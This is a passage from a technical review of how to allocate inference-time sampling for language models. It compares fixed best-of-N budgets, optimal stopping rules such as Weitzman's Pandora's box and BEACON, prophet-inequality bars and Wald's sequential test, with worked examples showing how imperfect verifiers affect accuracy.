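SPLIT can plan well with inaccurate forecasts because it only needs to rank the options correctly. If every forecast is ten points too high, the best option still comes first. On MATH, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the plan lost only 0.54 points. But the choice of statistical model does matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the verifier accepts the same share of correct patches on every task lost 2.4 points, about as much as the fixed threshold. A version that automatically chose between statistical models lost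 0.6 points.

These results support tuning on labelled data more than they support a single budget for every query. The best combination in hindsight is one plan applied to every task, so a small gap from it doesn't show how much setting a separate budget for each task could help. The allocation tests also used pass-or-fail selection, where extra candidates never reduce accuracy. For choosing the top-scoring patch on SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power-law fit.

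Iyengar compared the fixed plan with a more flexible one on CodeContests. The flexible plan stopped each task at its first accepted program, spent the unused budget on unsolved tasks, and updated the choice of model along the way. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.56 points across four budgets, and from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest. The fixed plan was therefore only slightly less accurate, but reallocating the budget could gain little on this benchmark because no model solves most of the tasks and the tests rarely accept wrong programs.

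A tuned budget can also go out of date when the model changes. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger model whose mistakes were harder for the same tests to catch. A team that upgrades its model therefore needs to measure the verifier again before reusing its old N.

### Queries that peak early and queries that peak late

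The main objection to a single budget is that an average can hide the difference between queries that do best with few candidates and queries that do best with many. For example, if the exponent in the artificial curve from the HedgeTune test is changed from 12 to 2 for half of the queries and to 50 for the other half, the first group does best with two or three candidates and the second with 50 or 51.

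| Candidates | Early group | Late group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Every choice of N is poor for at least one group, but a team could miss this because the average is nearly flat from 2 candidates to 50. The average has two peaks, at 4 and 30 candidates, with a dip at 11. HedgeTune's equation has a solution near each of these three points, so a numerical search could settle on the dip.

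Defenders of fixed budgets can reply by setting a separate budget for each group. With two candidates for the early group and 50 for the late group, the average rises from 0.41 to 0.68. Both budgets are still fixed in advance, so the candidates can be generated in parallel and the choice is easy to audit. Gui and colleagues similarly set a separate cap for each pairing of task and reward model, and check each cap on held-out data.

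The benefit of grouping depends on how far apart the turning points are. If the late group's exponent were 6, that group would do best with six or seven candidates. A shared budget of four would then give 0.64, compared with 0.68 for separate budgets. Imperfect grouping can also help. In the original example, putting 20% of each group's queries in the wrong group still gives an average of 0.56.

But the system must be able to assign a query to its group before sampling. It can usually tell a programming task from a mathematics problem, but that may not be enough. The MATH problems all belong to one task type, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solves about a third of them. If the wording of a problem doesn't show whether it is one of these, the system has to learn that from the candidates.

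## The case for stopping when another candidate costs more than it gains

A system can learn something about the query from the scores of the candidates it has already drawn. With optimal stopping theory, it can use those scores to weigh the expected gain from one more draw against its cost. Economists developed this approach for people looking for low prices or good job offers, long before anyone applied it to language models.

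### Pandora's boxes

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a searcher called Pandora who pays a fee to open each closed box and see the reward inside. She can stop at any time and take the best reward she has found, even if it came from an earlier box, an option called *recall*. Weitzman's main result covers boxes of different kinds, such as rival research projects. Sampling from one language model is a simpler case in which all the boxes are alike, so the only question is when to stop.

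Write v for the score of a new candidate and c for the cost of drawing it, in the same units as the score. The system should stop once its best score reaches the *bar* t at which

E[max(v − t, 0)] = c.

The left side is the expected improvement from one more draw when the best score so far is t. The new candidate adds v − t if it scores higher and nothing otherwise, because the system can still submit the previous best.

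Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One more draw then improves on a score of t by (1 − t)² / 2 on average. If a draw costs 0.02, this improvement equals the cost at t = 0.8, so the system stops at the first candidate that scores at least 0.8. One candidate in five scores that high, so the system draws five on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The candidate it submits scores 0.9 on average, for a net score of 0.8. If a draw costs 0.0002, the threshold is 0.98, the system draws 50 candidates on average, and the net score is 0.98.

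A fixed budget does worse than the stopping rule on the same scores. At a cost of 0.02, the best fixed N is six, with a net score of 0.74. Best-of-N needs nine candidates to reach an average score of 0.9 and 99 to reach 0.99, nearly twice as many as the stopping rule in each case. The stopping rule needs fewer because it doesn't keep sampling after an early success.

Limiting the number of draws doesn't change the stopping threshold. With a cost of 0.02 per draw and at most eight draws, the system still stops when a candidate scores at least 0.8. On 17% of queries, none of the eight candidates reaches 0.8, and the system selects the one with the highest score.

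Only the upper end of the score distribution affects the bar. If every candidate that scored below 0.8 scored 0 instead, the bar and the average number of draws would stay the same. Weitzman stresses that the bar is higher when the high rewards are more spread out. For example, suppose the scores were exponential with the same average as the even spread, 0.5. The system would then draw 25 candidates on average instead of five at a cost of 0.02, and 2,500 instead of 50 at a cost of 0.0002.

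### Why looking one draw ahead is enough

The formula compares stopping now with drawing exactly one more candidate, although the system could draw many more. This shortcut works because the best score so far never falls. Once that score reaches the bar, the next draw isn't worth its cost, and neither is any later one. Below the bar, one more draw is worth its cost even if the system stops right after it.

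The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a newer interpretation of the rule. The idea can be illustrated with a backer who pays for every draw and in return collects the part of every drawn score above t. That part averages c per draw, so the system's average result is the same as if it had paid for the draws itself. But with the backer, the system can never keep more than t. Therefore no stopping rule can achieve an average net score above t, and stopping at the first score above t achieves exactly t.

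Weitzman also solved a case that fits a pass-or-fail verifier. If an accepted candidate is worth R and the verifier accepts a share s of candidates, the bar is R − c / s. If s is greater than c / R, the system should keep drawing until the first acceptance, however long that takes. If s is smaller, it shouldn't draw at all.

Weitzman noted that his model leaves out, among other things, parallel search and learning about the reward distribution during the search. Language-model sampling needs both. A system rarely knows the score distribution for a new query, and reward-model scores for one query can all be far higher than those for another.

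### Learning the score distribution during the search

When the distribution is unknown, each draw provides a candidate and some information about the distribution. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied a shopper who starts with beliefs about prices, updates them at every shop and can't return to an earlier shop. The shopper's best policy may no longer be a single cut-off price.

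In the following invented example, a system should stop after a low score but continue after a higher one, even if it can return to earlier candidates. Suppose that on half of all queries every candidate scores 0.3. On the other half, 10% of candidates score 0.6 and 90% score 0.9. If each draw costs 0.02, the system should stop after a first score of 0.3, because every other candidate will also score 0.3. It should continue after a first score of 0.6, because the next candidate will probably score 0.9.

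Rothschild found that a single cut-off is still optimal for a standard family of starting beliefs, the Dirichlet distributions. The cut-off gets more lenient over time, because shoppers who keep seeing high prices become discouraged. *Optimal Search with Learning* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 1990) extended the analysis to searchers with recall. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that cut-offs are optimal for a large class of learning rules when searchers have recall and the boxes are of different kinds. *Robust Sequential Search* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2020) avoids committing to any one set of beliefs by proposing a single rule as a compromise among searchers whose beliefs differ.

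Normal distributions are a natural model for reward-model scores, but they don't allow a single cut-off when both the mean and the variance are unknown. Baucells and Zorc (2024) solved this case in *Search in the Dark* and found that the scores at which it is best to stop may form one or two bounded intervals. A searcher may therefore do best to stop at a good score but continue after an even better one. Early in the search, there may be no score at which stopping is best.

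Both effects arise because a surprising score changes the estimated spread. Suppose the searcher starts with no information about the mean or variance, each draw costs 0.1, and the first two candidates both score 0. If the third scores 0.3, the updated model predicts that a fourth would raise the best score by 0.07 on average, which is less than it costs. If the third scores 3, the predicted gain is 0.73, because such a high score suggests that the distribution is wide. If the first two instead score 0 and 1, the predicted gain from a fourth draw is at least 0.21 whatever the third scores, so the searcher should continue.

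Baucells and Zorc recover a simple rule by rescaling the best score. The searcher subtracts the estimated mean from that score, divides by the estimated spread, and stops if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the cost of another candidate divided by the same spread.

### A confidence bound on the bar

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply Weitzman's rule to language models by estimating the bar as candidates arrive. At each step they compute an upper confidence bound, a value the true bar is unlikely to exceed, and stop when the best score so far reaches it. They use a high estimate because stopping too early can't be corrected, while each further draw improves the estimate and tightens the bound.

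If scores are exponentially distributed, for example, the bar is m × ln(m / c), where m is the average score, so an upper bound on m gives an upper bound on the bar. Kalayci and colleagues prove that when the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss relative to a searcher who knows the distribution is at most about one candidate's average score, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Real reward models need an extra step, because their scales vary so much between queries. Kalayci and colleagues define a benchmark for each query, usually the 99th percentile of its scores, and convert every score into an *acceptance rate*. A candidate at or above the benchmark has a rate of 1. A candidate one point below it has a rate of 0.54, and one two points below has 0.24. The formula is twice the chance that the candidate would beat one at the benchmark, under the Bradley–Terry model of paired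 comparisons. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of candidates and score them.
2. Take the exponential of each score and fit an exponential curve to those above the median.
3. Use a low estimate of the curve's scale to set the benchmark.
4. Use a high estimate of the scale to calculate the bar, expressed as an acceptance rate.
5. Stop if the best candidate's acceptance rate reaches the bar. Otherwise draw another and repeat.

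The adaptive rule was tested on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, using 960 stored answers for each combination. At equal average budgets, it found a higher-scoring answer than a fixed N in about 54% of comparisons, with ties counting as half. With very small budgets, it did no better than a fixed N.

A variant lets the user set a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. For targets of 75% and above, it matched the acceptance rate of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer draws. The reduction was largest for high targets but shrank close to 100%, where the system often used up its maximum number of draws. If scores were evenly spread and their distribution fully known, the reduction would be nearly 50%. It is smaller in practice because the system has to learn the distribution and real scores are not evenly spread.

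All these results measure quality by the reward model's own score. They show that the algorithm finds high scores efficiently. If the highest-scoring answers were worse than those just below them, the experiments would still have counted as successes.

### BEACON

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a stopping rule on Baucells and Zorc's solution and tests it on questions with known answers. The rule assumes that the scores for each query follow a Normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. It starts with no information about either, so it needs three candidates before its first decision. After that, it tracks only the number of candidates drawn, the best score, and the estimated mean and spread.

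Before any query arrives, Wan and colleagues compute a table of indices. Each index is the highest standardized cost at which another draw is still worthwhile, given the number of draws so far and the standardized best score. The table takes into account every draw remaining up to a limit, usually 32. For each query, the system looks up the index and stops if the index is no greater than the cost c divided by the estimated spread. One table works for all queries with the same limit.

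The main experiment used 120 mathematics problems: 50 from MATH-500, 30 from the AIME competition and 40 from the AMC. With Qwen2.5-7B and the Nemotron reward model, BEACON reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 candidates, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32 and 43.0% for a single candidate. The table gives the results for all six pairings.

| Model | Reward model | BEACON accuracy | Average draws | Best-of-32 accuracy |
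|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Nemotron | 32.8% | 15.8 | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Skywork | 32.0% | 16.1 | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nemotron | 54.0% | 6.5 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork | 54.0% | 7.0 | 55.0% |
| Grok-3-mini | Nemotron | 94.8% | 5.0 | 95.5% |
| Grok-3-mini | Skywork | 94.2% | 5.5 | 95.0% |

The 80% saving on Qwen isn't directly comparable to the 15% to 35% that Kalayci and colleagues found, because the baselines differ. Kalayci and colleagues compared their rule with the fixed N that gives the same quality, while Wan and colleagues compared theirs with 32 draws and accepted slightly lower accuracy. A fixed budget well below 32 might also have lost only a point or two. In a fairer test, Wan and colleagues report that BEACON is more accurate than best-of-N at the same average number of draws.

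Drawing candidates in batches recovers much of the time a stopping rule loses by waiting for each score. With batches of four, BEACON ran 2.3 times as fast as with single draws, and the average number of candidates rose only from 15.8 to 17.2.

BEACON also has a version for pass-or-fail verifiers, which learns the acceptance rate as it generates candidates. Suppose all acceptance rates are initially equally likely and an accepted candidate is worth 1. After k rejections in a row, the predicted chance that the next candidate passes is 1 / (k + 2). At a cost of 0.02 per candidate, the system stops after 48 rejections. If the rate were known, it would either generate candidates until one passed or not generate any.

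### When the score is not the payoff

In the Pandora's box problem, opening a box reveals what the reward is worth, but a system with an imperfect verifier learns only a score, which the stopping rules treat as the payoff. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their proof that the rule is optimal assumes accurate scores, and that systematic errors could make the rule stop at the wrong time.

The invented verifier from the discussion of calibration curves, whose top 5% of candidates are correct only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest of the upper half, shows what can go wrong. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Weitzman's rule gives these results:

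| Cost of a draw | Bar | Average draws | Average score submitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 20% |

As the cost per draw falls, the score of the submitted candidate rises but accuracy falls. At the lowest cost, accuracy is below the 33% the system would get by submitting a single unchecked candidate. The rule still achieves the highest net score that any stopping rule could.

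Lowering the cost of a draw always raises the bar for stopping. When the cost falls by a small amount, the bar rises by that amount multiplied by the average number of draws, so it rises faster when searches are already long. As the cost approaches zero, the bar approaches the highest possible score. Rothschild proved that searchers who learn as they search also become more demanding as costs fall, whatever they believed at the start. A high cost can keep a system away from the scores where its verifier fails, but this protection disappears as inference gets cheaper.

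Verifier errors also raise the score at which the system stops, because they spread out the high scores. Scores alone can't distinguish a heavy-tailed error from a small chance of an excellent answer, so the system keeps generating candidates. With recall, the system keeps its highest-scoring candidate, so a wrong answer with an extreme score can be replaced only by a candidate that scores even higher.

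BEACON guards only against low outliers. If a score falls below the first percentile of the model's predictions, the system replaces it with the current mean when updating its estimates. Wan and colleagues leave high outliers unchanged because the stopping rule depends on the upper tail, but those are the scores that cause harm when the verifier is unreliable.

The method of Kalayci and colleagues treats every score above its benchmark the same, so even with free draws the bar can't rise beyond the estimated 99th percentile, which a candidate reaches after about 100 draws on average. This limit helps if the verifier fails on only one candidate in 10,000, but not with the invented verifier, whose errors begin at the 95th percentile. The user could set a lower benchmark, but would need labelled answers to know where to put it.

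The cost setting could serve the same purpose. Wan and colleagues suggest running BEACON on 50 to 100 queries with several values of c, then choosing the value at which further draws stop adding much accuracy. A team that did this with the invented verifier would set the cost at about 0.125, even if the computation for a draw cost a thousandth of that. The setting would then reflect the verifier's unreliability rather than the cost of a draw, and the team would again need labelled data to tune it. Alternatively, a system could replace each score with the candidate's expected true value before applying the rule, which changes how it selects candidates and when it stops.

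### Whether stopping early raised accuracy

BEACON's results show little sign of harm from further draws, at least up to 32. When Wan and colleagues lowered the cost parameter from 0.5 to 0.01, the average number of draws rose from 4.1 to 28.4 and accuracy rose from 47.8% to 54.2%. Accuracy increased at every step, though the last ten draws added less than a percentage point.

The one possible exception is LLaMA-3.2-3B with the Skywork reward model, where BEACON scored 32.0% with about 16 draws and best-of-32 scored 31.0%. Proxy exploitation would produce this pattern, but the one-point difference is about one problem out of 120.

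Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, using the same language model and the Nemotron reward model. The standard errors were 1.6 points for BEACON and 1.3 for best-of-32. If the Skywork runs varied as much and were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, twice the gap, which would put the result well within noise.

Best-of-32 was ahead in the other eleven of the twelve comparisons. It led by 0.6 to 1.2 points in the remaining five mathematics pairings, and it led in all six pairings on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The LLaMA and Skywork pairing, which had done better with early stopping in mathematics, scored 1.5 points lower with it on AlpacaEval. The comparisons share prompts and models, so they aren't independent, but together they suggest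 that stopping early usually lowered scores slightly. Accuracy may still have peaked early on some of the 120 problems without this showing in the average, and no run went past 32 draws, as a system would if each candidate took much less compute.

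## The case for taking the first candidate above a bar

A system can also fix a bar in advance and submit the first candidate that scores above it. Weitzman's rule also stops at a bar, but it raises the bar when candidates take less computing time to generate. A fixed bar does not depend on how much computing time the system has.

Some of the theory behind such rules comes from *prophet inequalities*, which put an upper limit on how much a person can lose by having to accept or refuse each offer as it arrives.

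### The gambler and the prophet

A gambler sees n independent, nonnegative values one at a time and knows the distribution of each. After seeing each value, the gambler must either take it and stop or lose it for good. A prophet sees all the values in advance and takes the largest.

Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved in the 1970s that the gambler can always get at least half of the prophet's average (Correa, Foncea and colleagues, 2018, *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities*). Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, showed that a single bar is enough to guarantee this. The bar is the median of the largest value, so there is an even chance that at least one value clears it.

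The proof uses M for the prophet's average, T for the bar, and r for the chance that at least one value clears the bar. When one does, the gambler collects T plus the amount by which the accepted value exceeds T. The T contributes rT on average.

For the second part, the gambler reaches any given value with probability at least 1 − r, because 1 − r is the chance that no value clears the bar at all. The gambler therefore collects, on average, at least a share 1 − r of the total excess of all the values over T. That total is at least the excess of the largest value, which averages at least M − T. Altogether the gambler gets at least

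rT + (1 − r)(M − T).

This equals M / 2 whenever r is one half or T is M / 2.

No rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's average. Suppose the first value is always 1, and the second is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The gambler averages 1 whether they take the first value or wait for the second. The prophet, who knows both values in advance, takes the larger one and averages 1.99. As the 100 is replaced by larger and proportionally rarer values, the prophet's average approaches 2 while the gambler's stays at 1.

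Candidates for one query all come from the same distribution, which rules out this example and improves the guarantee. In 1982, Hill and Kertz found the best possible constant for each number of values. The gambler can always get at least 74.5% of the prophet's average, but only by lowering the bar as fewer values remain.

A single bar guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The gambler sets the bar at the level that one value in n exceeds, so for large n there is a 63% chance that at least one value clears it. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2024) characterize the exact guarantees for single-bar rules in *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities*.

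### What survives when the verifier errs

The gambler in these results sees the true value of each offer, while a system with an imperfect verifier has only a score. Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (1998) studied this harder problem in *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*. In their example, a firm hiring a typist tests one applicant a day. The firm cares about long-term performance but sees only the test result, and it has to decide on the spot.

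Their solution replaces each true value with its expected value given the score. If the candidates are independent, a gambler who sees only scores can do exactly as well as one who plays the classical game with these expected values, and the same holds for a prophet who sees all the scores. All the classical guarantees therefore carry over, including half the prophet's expected value with a single bar and 74.5% of it when the distributions are identical. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gambler's accuracy is also at most 25 percentage points below the prophet's.

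The bar has to apply to a candidate's expected true value, though, not to its raw score. For candidates from one query, the calibration curve gives the expected value at each score. With the invented verifier whose top-scoring 5% of candidates are mostly wrong, a bar of 50% on expected value accepts candidates between the 50th and 95th score percentiles and rejects those above. A team needs labelled answers to set such a bar.

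If the system applies the bar to raw scores, the guarantee covers only the score. The prophet then picks the highest-scoring candidate, which is best-of-N, so the gambler's average score is at least 63% of best-of-N's, provided that scores are never negative. This guarantee is of little use if best-of-N is choosing wrong answers.

The guarantee also fails against a prophet who sees the true values. Assaf and colleagues give the example of a verifier whose verdicts are coin flips. If each of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of being correct, the prophet finds a correct one 63% of the time, but the gambler picks blindly and is right 1% of the time. As each candidate's chance of being correct falls, the prophet's advantage approaches a factor of n, the number of candidates, which is the largest possible.

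Kim and Perchet's *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (2026) shows that the advantage can grow without limit even when the scores are informative. In its example, the verifier's errors are Gaussian and the pass rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a fixed pass rate, best-of-N would approach 100% accuracy under these errors, but here correct candidates become rare faster than the top score becomes convincing. With 1,000 candidates, a pass rate of one in 1,000 and errors of scale 1, a prophet who sees the true values succeeds 63% of the time. Picking the highest score, the best possible strategy using scores alone, succeeds less than 2% of the time.

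Kim and Perchet recover the 63% guarantee by also assuming that each candidate has measurable features and that its true value is an exact linear function of them with unknown weights. The gambler estimates the weights from an initial stretch of candidates, then takes the first candidate whose cautiously estimated value clears the bar. The guarantee holds as n grows, provided the prophet's average doesn't shrink too fast. But once the gambler knows the weights, they can calculate the true values from the features, and the noise no longer matters. A language-model system with such features would have a nearly perfect verifier, so this result doesn't help much with an imperfect one.

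### Stored candidates can wait

Most language-model systems can keep every candidate they generate, so a guarantee that assumes no recall, meaning no return to rejected candidates, is weaker than they need. Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the system can draw at most ten candidates. With a bar of 0.9 and no recall, it ends with nothing 35% of the time and averages 0.62, counting nothing as 0. Lowering the bar to about 0.73, the best single bar, raises the average to 0.83.

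With recall, the system can keep the bar at 0.9 and submit the best earlier candidate if none of the ten clears it. It then averages 0.90, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10, and draws 6.5 candidates on average instead of ten. If it drew all ten, it would match a prophet who sees the same scores.

Partial recall doesn't improve the worst case when the values have different distributions. Kim and Perchet prove that one half is still the limit even if the gambler can go back to any of the last n − 1 values. If a row of zeros separates the certain 1 from the final gamble in the earlier example, the gambler can no longer go back to the 1 once the last value arrives.

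The no-recall guarantee matters when the system has to act on an answer immediately. For example, an agent that proposes trades at prices that expire within seconds can't go back to an earlier proposal.

### A fixed bar doesn't get stricter with a larger budget

A better argument for a fixed bar than prophet inequalities is that the bar turns graded scores into a pass-or-fail verdict, so extra draws can only reduce abstentions. For one query with a fixed pass rate, an accepted candidate is as likely to be correct on the fiftieth draw as on the first.

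Best-of-N in effect raises its bar with every draw. The winner's average rank is N / (N + 1), which is the 67th percentile with two candidates and the 98th with 64. If computing became cheaper, a team using the invented verifier with a bar fixed at the 50th percentile would still get 56% accuracy, while a team that spent the savings on a larger N would see its accuracy fall towards 20%.

The timing of an acceptance does matter in the *secretary problem*, where the aim is to pick the single best of n applicants. *Optimal Stopping Methodology for the Secretary Problem with Random Queries* (Moustakides, Liu and Milenkovic, 2021) studies a version in which the employer can consult an expert who may be wrong. Suppose the expert endorses the best applicant 90% of the time and any other applicant 10% of the time. If the tenth of 100 applicants is the strongest so far and the expert endorses them,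 they have a 50% chance of being the best of all. For the fiftieth applicant in the same position, the chance is 90%. Stopping at the first endorsement is therefore not always optimal. This problem doesn't arise for a query where any correct answer will do, because later candidates can't make an earlier correct answer wrong.

### A bar and best-of-N at equal compute

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rules at the same average number of draws. It uses the verifier's *ROC curve*, which plots the true-acceptance rate against the false-acceptance rate for every possible bar. If a share s of candidates clears a given bar, the system needs 1 / s draws on average, and its accuracy is the share of those clearing candidates that are correct.

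The comparison depends on whether the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. The slope at a given bar is how often correct candidates get that score divided by how often wrong ones do. A concave curve therefore means that a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness or, equivalently, that the calibration curve never falls.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve is concave, taking the first candidate above the bar is at least as accurate as best-of-N. The proof covers a single query whose answers are either right or wrong, with no cap on draws and the bar set so that the average number of draws is exactly N.

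With a perfect verifier and a pass rate of 20%, drawing candidates until one is accepted takes five draws on average and always gives a correct answer. Best-of-5 is right only 67% of the time, because some batches contain no correct candidate while others contain several. Stopping at the first accepted candidate saves draws when a correct one appears early, which leaves more for problems where the first five all fail.

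The advantage disappears at very large budgets because, as the bar and N rise, both rules approach the same limit, the precision at the very top of the score range. Raising the bar therefore can't make up for a verifier that fails in that range.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on individual questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled and scored 1,000 answers per question, then resampled from these to simulate both rules. The results closely matched the predictions from the ROC curve. Taking the first answer above the bar also beat best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B as the verifier, although that verifier's curve was not fully concave.

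They then applied a single bar to every question in GSM8K, and did the same for MATH-500. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and two larger Qwen3 models scored them. The bar was more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but best-of-N caught up at larger ones. They stopped after 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if no answer had cleared the bar. A system with recall could have submitted the best rejected answer instead, so the test somewhat understates what a bar can achieve.

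With a curve that isn't concave, best-of-N can win. The table compares the two rules for the invented verifier.

| Average draws | Bar (percentile) | Accuracy with the bar | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50th | 56% | 44% |
| 4 | 75th | 52% | 49% |
| 8 | 88th | 44% | 46% |
| 16 | 94th | 28% | 38% |
| 32 | 97th | 20% | 28% |
| 64 | 98th | 20% | 22% |

Taking the first candidate above a bar is most accurate at two draws, where it beats best-of-N with any number of draws. From eight draws on, it is less accurate than best-of-N with the same number of draws.

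### How strongly each rule selects

The reversal happens because, at equal compute, taking the first candidate above a bar selects more strongly than best-of-N. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of selection as the average factor by which it makes the submitted answers more likely than they were under the model alone. The paper calls a limit on this factor "coverage", which is different from the chance that at least one candidate is correct.

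If a share s of candidates clears a bar, taking the first one that does makes each candidate above the bar 1 / s times as likely to be selected as in a single draw. This factor is also the average number of draws needed. For best-of-N, the factor averages N² / (2N − 1) over the selected candidates, or roughly N / 2. With an average of eight draws, a bar has a factor of 8, compared with 4.3 for best-of-8. Stronger selection helps if higher scores are always better, but if the top scores are misleading, a bar reaches them with fewer draws. Fixing the bar at the 50th percentile keeps the factor at 2 whatever the budget, whereas best-of-64 has a factor of about 32.

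Mukherjee and colleagues also derive how far accuracy falls short of the ideal, which depends on *Youden's index*, the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate. Writing J for this index and p for the pass rate, their result means that waiting for the first acceptance improves on a single unchecked candidate by

p(1 − p)J / s.

In the earlier example of pass-or-fail selection, with a pass rate of 20% and a ceiling of 69%, J is 0.8 and the gain is 49 percentage points. If a verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates equally often, J and the gain are both zero, however many candidates the system rejects before accepting one.

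For users who want to stay close to the model's own behaviour, they propose a rule that sometimes accepts a candidate the verifier has rejected. This keeps the average factor within a chosen limit, whereas always waiting for an acceptance can exceed that limit. In their analysis and experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, rules of this kind suited tight limits and best-of-N suited loose ones.

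### Choosing and using a bar

The main objection to a fixed bar is that someone has to choose it, and a bar that works for one query may be useless for another. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on two queries but average 2 on the first and −3 on the second. A bar of 1 accepts 84% of candidates for the first query and about one in 32,000 for the second. The system would almost never stop on the second query, even if many of its candidates were correct.

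A bar on rank, such as the top tenth of candidates for the query, avoids this problem, but the system must draw enough candidates to find out where the top tenth begins. According to Kim and Perchet's review of earlier work, a gambler who starts with no knowledge of a shared distribution can guarantee only 37% of the prophet's average. Getting back to 63% takes a number of earlier samples proportional to n. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg, 2019) studies how to set a bar from such samples when the distributions differ. For a language model, though, the samples would themselves be candidates for the query, and the system could submit one of them.

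A rank bar also takes the same average number of draws on every query, easy or hard, which is ten if the bar is set at the top tenth of candidates. The rule therefore loses much of the benefit of adjusting the number of draws to each query.

Some verifiers come closer to a common scale. Dorner and colleagues asked their verifier models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each answer was to be correct, and averaged five ratings. But as with the judge models, precision still varies with the pass rate even when the error rates stay the same. The table uses a bar that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones.

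| Pass rate | Average draws | Accuracy of the accepted candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 69% |
| 2% | 8.6 | 16% |

A fixed bar draws the most candidates on the queries where an accepted candidate is least likely to be correct. For any one query, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct stays the same however many draws came before it, but across many queries, late acceptances come mostly from the hard ones. A long run of rejections therefore suggests that the candidate eventually accepted is less likely to be correct.

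A team can use labelled data to set the bar. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) describes a procedure for reward models that sets the bar so that a target share of wrong candidates clears it on one set of problems, then measures how often correct and wrong candidates clear it on other problems. This controls the average false-acceptance rate, but the rate on a difficult query may still be much higher.

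Labelled data can also show whether a verifier is worth using at all. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 12 language models, each of which solved problems and checked solutions from all 12, including its own. The solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. Results from a single round of checking predicted the gain in accuracy well, and more reliably for ten attempts than for three. These predictions were averages over whole datasets, so they are more useful for choosing a verifier than for setting a bar for one query.

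Dorner and colleagues point out that a fixed bar controls the budget only indirectly and makes parallel generation difficult. If a bar takes eight draws on average, about 4% of runs need more than 24. Drawing in batches shortens the wait, and by Iyengar's result it doesn't change the precision if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. If the system takes the highest-scoring one instead, it is doing best-of-N again among the accepted candidates, and larger batches will select more strongly.

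## The case for stopping by statistical test

A system that uses a bar looks at each candidate's score separately, while one that uses a statistical test adds up evidence across observations and stops once the total is strong enough. The observations can be votes, where each candidate counts as a vote for its final answer, or repeated checks of a single candidate.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, decides between two explanations of a stream of observations. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a query, A and B, one of them 60% of the time, and the test is used to determine which. A vote for A is 1.5 times as likely if A is the 60% answer as if B is, so each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. In natural logarithms, a vote for A adds 0.405 to a running total and a vote for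 B subtracts 0.405.

The test stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. If α and β are the acceptable error rates in the two directions, Wald's boundaries, as Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CONSOL*, give them, are

ln((1 − β) / α) and ln(β / (1 − α)).

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are plus and minus ln 19, or 2.94. Since 2.94 / 0.405 is 7.3, the test stops when one answer leads by 8 votes. Only the lead matters, so 8–0 and 40–32 are equally strong evidence.

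In this example, the test picks the rarer answer 3.8% of the time and takes 37 votes on average. A fixed-size vote needs about twice as many candidates to be as reliable. Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, credits Wald and Wolfowitz with the first proof that the test is optimal. This means that, whichever hypothesis is true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

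The number of votes adapts to the query. If the votes split 80–20, one answer reaches a lead of 8 after about 13 votes. But the error rate depends on the assumed split. If the true split is 51–49, the same rule takes 63 votes on average and picks the less common answer 42% of the time.

### Why peeking inflates errors

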